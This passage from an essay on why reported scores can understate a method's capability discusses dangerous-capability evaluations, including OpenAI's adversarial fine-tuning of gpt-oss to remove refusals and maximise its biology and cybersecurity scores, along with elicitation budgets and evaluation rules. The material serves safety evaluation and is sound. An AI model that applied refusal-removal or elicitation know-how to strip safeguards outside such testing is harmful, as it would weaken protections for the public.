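A method with a high asymptote on one task may also do badly on another. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They used Khatri's formula to predict the share of statements the model would have proved at least once by a given point in training. The fits were stable, with the asymptote varying by 1.1% when they removed up to 30% of the scores from the end of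 the run or half of them at random. They still regard the fits as an additional measure, not a substitute for long runs.

Bailey and colleagues used CISPO, ScaleRL's training loss, as one of their baselines because Khatri and colleagues had found that it reached a higher asymptote than the alternatives. It did worst of the three reinforcement-learning methods Bailey's team tried. They attribute this to entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become too alike. The two teams also used different metrics: Khatri's is pass@1, while Bailey's is closer to pass@k because each statement needs only one successful proof. A loss of variety therefore lowers Bailey's score more.

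## Dangerous-capability tests, where a lower bound is not enough

Researchers who stop training a new method too early usually underestimate it, which at least errs on the side of caution. In a test of whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, stopping too early makes the model look safer than it is, and its developer may then release it without the safeguards it needs.

### What the tests measure

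Developers and government institutes test whether models could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They first choose a capability threshold, the level at which a model would make severe harm significantly easier and would need stronger safeguards. They can't test the harm itself, so they use safer substitutes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several, including multiple-choice questions, tasks that the model carries out with software tools, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task.

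The results depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give on a test. Google DeepMind's researchers aim for the score that a motivated attacker could probably reach with comparable effort. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses scores zero even if it could do the task. Elicitation includes further training because anyone who has the weights can easily remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Google DeepMind also cites a project that used tools and prompting, among other techniques, to raise scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

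### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if an attacker could get it to score 60. The testers' score is a lower bound on what an attacker could reach. If testers get 65, that is enough to show that the model is dangerous. If they get 45, the model is under the threshold only if an attacker could add fewer than 15 points with more training or better tools. The test result alone doesn't show that, especially if the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

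To argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, a developer therefore needs an upper bound on that ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) advises developers who make this argument to show a large safety margin, because better tools may make a model more capable after its release. Some developers set their warning level below the real threshold, at a point they expect a model to pass some months earlier. This works only if the margin is larger than g, so someone still has to estimate g.

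The upper bound also has to be for an attacker with a particular budget and skills. Testers can try to find out what such an attacker could do with the model today, but no test can establish what anyone could ever do with it.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and continue training it, and OpenAI cannot take it back. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to see how close an attacker could get to the capability level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

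The OpenAI team imagined a skilled attacker with good reinforcement-learning software and a computing budget between $1 million and $10 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to stop the model refusing and to improve its scores in the two subjects.

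The released model scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero was a valid lower bound on the model's capability but useless as an estimate of it. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average.

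Fine-tuning helped much less with cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored 0% in five simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

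### Had the scores levelled off?

Wallace and colleagues plot a biology score against the number of training steps and report substantial gains over the run, but they don't say whether the gains had stopped by the end. They also don't report how many steps they trained for or how much the training cost. The seven-figure budget is that of the attacker they imagine, and they don't say they spent that much themselves.

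For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used early stopping, with a separate set of challenges as the validation set. That run probably ended because its validation score had stalled, but Apicella and colleagues' experiments showed that a run can stop this way long before it reaches its best score. Wallace and colleagues do not give their patience setting.

There are some reasons to think that more training would have added little. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before these experiments. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and using a web browser, and probably neither needs a very long run. In cybersecurity, the model often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches, and training on more challenges of the same kind may not fix that. The team also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and having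 the model choose among several next actions, but neither method added more than four percentage points.

But the earlier reinforcement learning is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 Think improved further when Ai2 extended its first reinforcement-learning run. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic and they did not try further pre-training.

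Their experiment is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, since it shows that a capable team tried to reach High and did not. But readers cannot tell how much of a $10 million budget the team used or what the rest would have added, so they cannot conclude that an attacker with that much money would also fail.

### Comparing gpt-oss with other open models

Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss model with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning any of the three. They note that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss adds to the existing risk, which is an error on the cautious side.

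To show that gpt-oss adds little to the risk, OpenAI needed an upper bound on its capability and a lower bound on its rivals' capability. All the scores were lower bounds, so the comparison would understate gpt-oss's lead if it had more left to gain than its rivals did. That is unlikely, because the team had already worked hard to improve gpt-oss and had done nothing to improve the rivals. I therefore think the claim that gpt-oss added little to the risk is more secure than the claim that nobody could fine-tune it to High.

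The first claim also matters less over time. Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers only compare each new model with existing ones, open models could reach High through a series of small steps, without any single release standing out.

### METR's criticism

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) counts eight of them as implemented, including five of the six it had marked as most urgent, and considers the sixth partly addressed.

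The sixth was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how far the fine-tuned model was from High or how much more training it would need to get there. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

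The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the model was a good idea, or to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication and had one passage removed. METR says its conclusions did not change.

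One of METR's six urgent recommendations was to clarify how much computing power the imagined attacker had, but none was to report how long OpenAI's own training runs had been.

### Scores that rise with the test budget

A model can also score too low because the test ends too soon. A training budget goes toward changing the model's weights, and those changes can help with many tasks. A test-time budget limits how many tokens the model may use on a task. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the user has to spend tokens again on every new task. Anyone with access to a model can raise the test-time budget, even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

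*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the test ended, and the same reasoning applies to training runs. In AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. In a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

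A low token limit hides success on the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. It also estimated time horizons, here meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Even the longer figure may be too low, since the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million.

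AISI used the low limit in earlier work because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. Like the 12-hour cap on the physics simulations, the limit made models comparable but led to underestimates of what they could do.

Raising the token budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

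Where extra tokens do help, each further gain takes many more tokens than the last. AISI found that success on cybersecurity tasks rises by about the same amount every time the token budget doubles. If each doubling adds 5 points, another 20 points requires 16 times as many tokens. Testers may therefore run out of money before the score stops rising.

Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated how far repeated attempts could take gpt-oss. They fitted their cybersecurity results to the usual formula for pass@k with an added exponent, α:

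pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. If α is below 1, retries help less, because a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. With an α of 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think so many attempts would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed, but might be feasible for a well-funded one who can practise in private. The figure is an extrapolation, and they call the method naive.

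The two kinds of budget can also interact. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning under a short answer limit can make a model perform worse when it is given more tokens. A tester who fine-tunes a model under such a limit might therefore get a lower score than an attacker who uses the original weights with a large test-time budget. Testing both the original and fine-tuned models, as Wallace and colleagues did in most of their tests, reduces this risk.

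### What the rules ask for

Developers can voluntarily use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute also hosts, applies to the most advanced models.

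Developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning and changing the test-time budget, to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk. Their testing teams must also have enough time and enough compute, including for long test runs. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

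That is the only number the Code gives for elicitation effort. It does not set a minimum amount of fine-tuning or require the developer to show that scores have levelled off. A fixed minimum would go out of date quickly, but without one, two developers could both claim to have matched the same attacker after putting in very different amounts of effort.

Developers' own safety frameworks are usually less specific than the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them in December 2025. One criterion was whether developers justify the claim that their elicitation is as thorough as a potential attacker's would be. OpenAI scored 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they recognise the need and list some methods but give no quantities, such as how much computing power they would use for fine-tuning. Amazon scored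 25% because it promises to find the "outer bounds" of its models' dangerous capabilities but does not explain how. Five developers scored 0%.

Seven of the 12 also scored 10% or less on how they account for possible improvements after training, including fine-tuning. These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than it has promised. OpenAI had the best score for elicitation, yet its gpt-oss study does not report how long its fine-tuning runs were.

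### How quickly the assurance goes out of date

Even if testers correctly establish that an attacker with $1 million could not reach a dangerous level, the result may not hold for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for $0.0004 per question.

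The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower rate using the prices that companies charge for their models. Adjusted for quality, these prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination (test questions leaking into the training data) changed the result by 0.49 log points a year.

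The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that costs $1 million to reach today:

| Rate of decline | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, older scores) | $213,000 | $45,000 |
| 2.1-fold a year (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $482,000 | $232,000 |

The first two rows are probably closer to an attacker's situation, because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, and an attacker can choose the cheapest model. Zhu's figure for completed tasks is a reason for caution if the attack requires long, complicated work. None of the rates measures the cost of fine-tuning, which may fall faster or more slowly.

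Most of the decline also comes from new models, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss itself will become. As better open models appear, an attacker has less reason to use gpt-oss, and OpenAI's claim that it adds little to the overall risk becomes easier to defend. But any assurance that people with small budgets cannot reach a dangerous capability with any model goes out of date.

Retesting can help if it happens often enough. Microsoft has committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, partly to account for better fine-tuning and tools. At a rate of 13-fold a year, costs fall about 3.6-fold in six months, so its tests would need at least that much margin for their results to stay valid until the next round.

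### How much elicitation is enough?

A developer can reasonably reply that nobody can test a model without limit. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that there is always some way to improve a model's score, so there is no obvious place to stop. A cautious developer could put more effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but the researchers consider this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways. They conclude that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

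The Code's approach of matching realistic attackers is sensible because it replaces an impossible claim with one that testers can check. A large developer also has better training software and more experience than most attackers, so it should get more out of a model for the same money.

But matching one attacker's budget may not be enough. A developer usually has one team testing for a few weeks. Once the weights are public, many groups can try different approaches for years, share what they learn and build on one another's models. Their best result could exceed what the developer found, even if no single group spends more than the developer did. If the model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can retest it and tighten its safeguards when new techniques appear. OpenAI can't do that for the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so the case for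 spending more than a typical attacker is much stronger for open-weight models.

Developers could make these claims easier to check without publishing anything that helps an attacker. If Wallace and colleagues had reported how much compute their runs used and the scores at a quarter, half and all of it, readers could have seen whether the last doubling changed the scores. AISI is working on a similar check for test-time budgets. It wants to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by finding the point at which more tokens no longer let the model solve harder tasks.

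## How to tell whether a reported score understates a method

Most readers can't repeat a training run, so they depend on what its authors disclose. Some authors say that training was unfinished, but that alone doesn't tell a reader how much more the score would have improved or whether the ranking would have changed. Several checks can help answer those questions, ranging from examining a published learning curve to doing a series of new runs.

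### What authors disclose

*ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) presents an optimizer that stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In a test with a small model trained on simple stories, the two optimizers performed equally well after 3.2 billion tokens. The researchers report in an appendix that validation perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), was still falling at the last checkpoint. They don't give the rate of decline, but readers can calculate it from the table of scores throughout the run.

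In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a network that learns to simulate a four-legged robot, and trained it and several alternatives for 2,500 iterations on two processor cores. Singh reports that the training loss was still falling at the end of all 48 runs, by 0.09 to 1.99 per thousand iterations, and therefore presents the ranking as valid only for that budget.

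These slopes come from the training loss, which is a poor predictor of the errors that matter here. A version trained only to predict one step ahead from real data reached a lower training loss than the version trained on its own multi-step forecasts, but its long forecasts were worse than assuming that the robot's state never changes.

Singh also tested whether the ranking held with more training. The original design takes 32 past time steps as input and trains on 8-step forecasts. After 2,500 iterations, four variants beat it. One of them trained on 32-step forecasts and used 1.81 times as much computation per iteration. When Singh trained the original for 5,000 iterations, or 1.11 times that variant's total computation, the variant was still better on only one of four measures. The original was better on another, and the results on the other two were too close to rank them.

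Two variants that use fewer past steps initially beat the original with less than half its computation. After 10,000 iterations, the original passed them on three of the four measures. But Singh trained the variants for only 2,500 iterations, so this doesn't show which design would perform best if all of them trained for longer.

Singh's main result held with longer training, but the gap shrank. On two held-out recordings, the one-step version's error at the longest forecasts was 7.8 times the multi-step version's after 2,500 iterations, and 4.6 times after 10,000.

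### Comparing the slope with the noise

The easiest check uses a learning curve and a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. The reader measures how fast the score was rising near the end of the run, projects that rate over the extra training in question, and compares the projected gain with the variation between seeds. If accuracy rose by 0.2 points over the last tenth of a run, doubling the run's length would add another 2 points at the same rate. Most curves flatten, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If even the projected gain is well below the variation between seeds, longer training is unlikely to matter much.

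An estimate of run-to-run noise has to come from the same task as the reported score. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) reports 50 training runs for each combination of three image classifiers and three datasets. The standard deviation of the final accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, and both extremes came from the same network on different datasets. At 0.69, two runs of the same method could easily differ by a whole point.

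A falling learning rate can make the slope overstate or understate what a longer run could add, and the ZEMA experiments contain an example of each. In the small test, AdamW's perplexity fell by 0.57 over the last quarter of the run, compared with 0.44 over the second quarter. The learning rate decay probably caused much of that late improvement, so the slope would overstate the gain from a longer run.

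Dadsetan and colleagues also trained a larger, 162-million-parameter model. Its AdamW run was probably far from convergence, since it had used only about 20 tokens per parameter. Perplexity fell only from 22.80 to 22.79 over the last 50 million tokens, but the learning rate was by then close to a thousandth of its peak, so the small drop is weak evidence of convergence.

### Training once more, for longer

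A new run twice as long gives better evidence, provided its learning-rate schedule ends when the run does. Google warns against spending all the extra steps at too small a learning rate. For schedules with a constant phase, it tentatively suggests lengthening that phase and leaving the decay unchanged.

This check does not always find a problem. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models whose attention was limited to imitate human memory, and measured how well they predicted people's reading times. They trained the models for 10 epochs, while similar models usually get 20. To see whether this mattered, they trained two for 20 epochs, with the cosine schedule stretched to match. The table compares the final reading-time scores of the short and long runs, and the grammar scores at the middle and end of the long run. Higher is better for both.

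| Model | Reading-time fit, 10-epoch run | Reading-time fit, 20-epoch run | Grammar, epoch 10 of 20 | Grammar, epoch 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting Transformer | 479.6 | 477.5 | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Standard Transformer | 458.3 | 439.4 | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Neither model improved, so Bu and colleagues found little evidence of undertraining. The grammar result is fairly convincing, because a checkpoint from the middle of a schedule normally scores lower than the final one.

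The gap between the two models is less certain. On reading times it grew from 21.3 to 38.1 because the standard model got worse. Bu and colleagues used only one seed for this check, so the change may be noise. They also ran it on the smaller of their two model sizes and the smallest of their three text collections, which has 10 million tokens. Repeating so little text soon stops helping, so we can learn little from this check about the models they trained on 2 billion tokens.

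### A ladder of budgets

Comparing two training lengths shows whether a score or a lead has changed, but not whether the change is slowing down. To tell whether it is slowing, researchers need at least three training lengths, each a fixed multiple of the one before, with a separate run and a complete schedule for each.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, used budgets of one, two and four times a starting amount. They studied language models that pass text through the same layers about 16 times. Backpropagating through every pass takes a lot of compute, so they compared going back through the last eight passes with going back through only the last four. The four-pass version can make about 22% more updates in the same time.

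At the smallest budget, the four-pass version had the lower test loss with all five seeds, by 0.011 to 0.020. At four times that budget, it was ahead with only one seed out of four, by 0.001, and behind with the other three by 0.003 to 0.006. In a larger model, its lead also shrank, but it stayed ahead with both seeds. The evidence that the lead shrinks as the budget grows is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses. The comparison across budgets is also limited because only one seed has a result at the middle budget.

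Shen and Li also worked out why the lead shrank. They ran the four-pass version without its extra updates and found that the benefit of those updates fell by 0.020 to 0.025 between the smallest and largest budgets. The benefit of going back through eight passes fell by only 0.003 to 0.006. Extra updates help less once a model has had a lot of training, so other methods that win by fitting more updates into the same time will probably show a similar loss.

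A ladder can also guide the choice of settings. Google recommends this approach for teams that care most about using their computing efficiently. Each stage uses exponentially longer runs and rechecks earlier conclusions. Based on experience, Google's researchers expect dramatic gains from a new architecture to carry over to longer runs more often than good learning-rate schedules do, though they say the question needs more research.

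### Estimating what remains

With enough budgets, a reader can estimate how much a method still has to gain. Take an invented example in which researchers train a model at four budgets:

| Budget | Final loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.000 | – |
| 2× | 2.900 | 0.100 |
| 4× | 2.820 | 0.080 |
| 8× | 2.756 | 0.064 |

Each gain is 0.8 times the one before. If this continues, the next doublings will add 0.051, 0.041, 0.033 and so on, and the sum of all future gains is

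0.064 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.256.

The asymptote would then be 2.756 − 0.256 = 2.500.

A constant ratio is what a power law predicts. If the loss after D tokens is L∞ + aD^(−β), where L∞ is the asymptote, then multiplying the training by q lowers the loss by

a(1 − q^(−β))D^(−β).

Shen and Li use this formula to illustrate diminishing returns but do not fit it to their results. When q is 2, each gain is 2^(−β) times the previous one. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a β of about 0.32, not far from the 0.37 in the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula.

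Now suppose the longest run had finished at 2.760 instead of 2.756. The third gain would be 0.060, or 0.75 times the second. Using that latest ratio, the amount left to gain is

0.060 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.18.

A change of 0.004 in one loss has cut the estimate by 30%. A different seed could easily change the loss by that much, because the standard deviation across Dwyer's six seeds was nine times as large.

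The strongest check is to fit the curve without the longest run and see whether it predicts that run's result. Three losses are enough to determine the three constants in the power law. In the example, the first three predict 2.756 for the fourth. The forecast would also count as good if the result were 2.760, but the estimated remaining improvement would then be 0.18 instead of 0.256. The estimates for the next doubling differ much less, with the loss falling by 0.045 instead of 0.051. As with ScaleRL's S-shaped curves, a successful test therefore supports a forecast one doubling ahead better than it supports an asymptote.

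Much of the estimated gain may also require an impractical amount of training. With a ratio of 0.8, eight times as much training would produce only about half of the 0.256. Getting 90% of it would take more than 1,000 times as much training.

### Plateaus, dips and crossings

All these forecasts assume that a curve will continue as it began. Extrapolating from the slope of Du and colleagues' reinforcement-learning plateau would have missed almost all of the gain that followed when they raised the learning rate again. A ladder of runs, each with a full learning-rate schedule, would have had a better chance of revealing that gain, because the longer runs would have kept a useful learning rate for more steps.

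Learning curves can also get worse, which a power law of this kind cannot represent. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) is a database of learning curves for 28 methods, including decision trees and small neural networks, on 265 datasets. In the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, about 14% of the curves were clearly irregular, meaning that the error rose at some point or that progress sped up when it should have slowed down. About 7% ended worse than they had been earlier. Irregular curves were rare for decision trees (1.5%) and common for small neural networks (28%), although rescaling the input data fixed most of the networks' problems.

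These percentages don't apply directly to training time. Yan and colleagues plotted error against the number of training examples, and training a model on new examples is different from training it longer on the same ones. They list three other databases, TaskSet, LCBench and BUTTER, that record neural networks' progress epoch by epoch.

Their findings about forecasting are still a useful warning. When they fitted standard formulas, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that got worse at some point than on those that never did. The number of points on a curve may matter too. In an earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many points per curve, they could detect irregularities in only about 8% of curves. Testing a method at only three or four budgets could therefore miss a temporary dip.

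When learning curves cross, an early ranking of methods can be misleading, even if each curve is smooth. Yan and colleagues tested successive halving, a procedure that compares many methods on a small budget, drops the worst, and repeats with a larger budget. It almost always picked the best or second-best method when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably when they crossed often, because it could drop the eventual winner in an early round. A reader who wants to know which of two methods will win needs a forecast for each, and if the plausible ranges overlap, the ranking is still uncertain.

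### Tuning budgets are something else

Researchers sometimes call a score a lower bound because they didn't tune the method, which is different from not training it for long enough. In the larger test, Dadsetan and colleagues ran ZEMA at a learning rate that earlier researchers had chosen for AdamW. ZEMA reached a perplexity of 22.18, against 22.79 for AdamW, and they describe the result as a lower bound on ZEMA's performance in that test. This is reasonable for ZEMA's own score, because a search over learning rates that included the copied one could not end with a worse validation result.

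ZEMA's lead of 0.61 is not necessarily a lower bound, because Dadsetan and colleagues did not search for AdamW's learning rate either. They took it from the earlier paper, which reported a perplexity of 21.86 for AdamW, but they had to use a different selection of the same text. Tuning might therefore have improved AdamW more than ZEMA.

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how results depend on tuning. The paper is often cited under the name of Jesse Dodge, another member of the team. Suppose researchers try N random settings and record the best validation score of each run. The formula estimates the best score that someone could expect from only n tries:

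E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n).

The sum runs over the distinct scores v the researchers observed, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of their runs that scored v or less. Raising that share to the power n gives the chance that all n tries score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best try scores exactly v.

For example, suppose four runs score 70, 71, 72 and 75. With two tries, the chance that both score 72 or less is (3/4)², or about 0.56, so the chance that the best is 75 is about 0.44. Multiplying each score by its chance of being the best and adding the results gives an expected best score of 73.0.

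*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is biased, finds that it tends to be too low, and derives an unbiased alternative. One reason it is too low in the example is that the formula allows the same run to count as both tries, which wastes the second one. Averaging over the six pairs of different runs gives 73.3.

Even a biased curve can show that a ranking depends on the number of tries. Card and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, but the network overtook it with more. They also estimated that matching one published result would take about 18 days of processor time, which the original paper had not mentioned.

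But this curve cannot show whether the individual runs were long enough, because it tracks the tuning budget rather than the training budget. It always flattens towards the best score the researchers observed, even if every run stopped while still improving, so the flat end is not evidence that the runs converged.

### What a paper should state

Card and colleagues list the range of settings searched, the hardware, the average running time, the number of tries and links to the code for their own experiments. They recommend that others report such details along with validation scores. They checked 50 papers chosen at random from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, and found that none reported everything they recommend. This doesn't show how many of the papers failed to mention unfinished training. Even if a paper reported every item above, readers might not be able to tell whether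 its runs had converged.

A few additions would fix that, and most of the information is already in the training logs:

- the length of every run, the learning-rate schedule, and whether the run ended because of a time limit or because the score had stopped improving (with the patience setting);
- the validation score at several points, the position of the best checkpoint (as Podstawski recommends), and the data used to choose it;
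- the number of seeds and the spread between them;
- the number of settings tried for each method, including the baseline, and the length of the runs used to choose between them;
- the meaning of any "lower bound", which could refer to the score of one run, the potential of the method or its lead over another method.

Authors who claim that their method is better in general, and not just within the budget they tested, also need at least one longer run. If they can do only one, it should usually be a run of the baseline, with its own full schedule, to see whether the baseline catches up.
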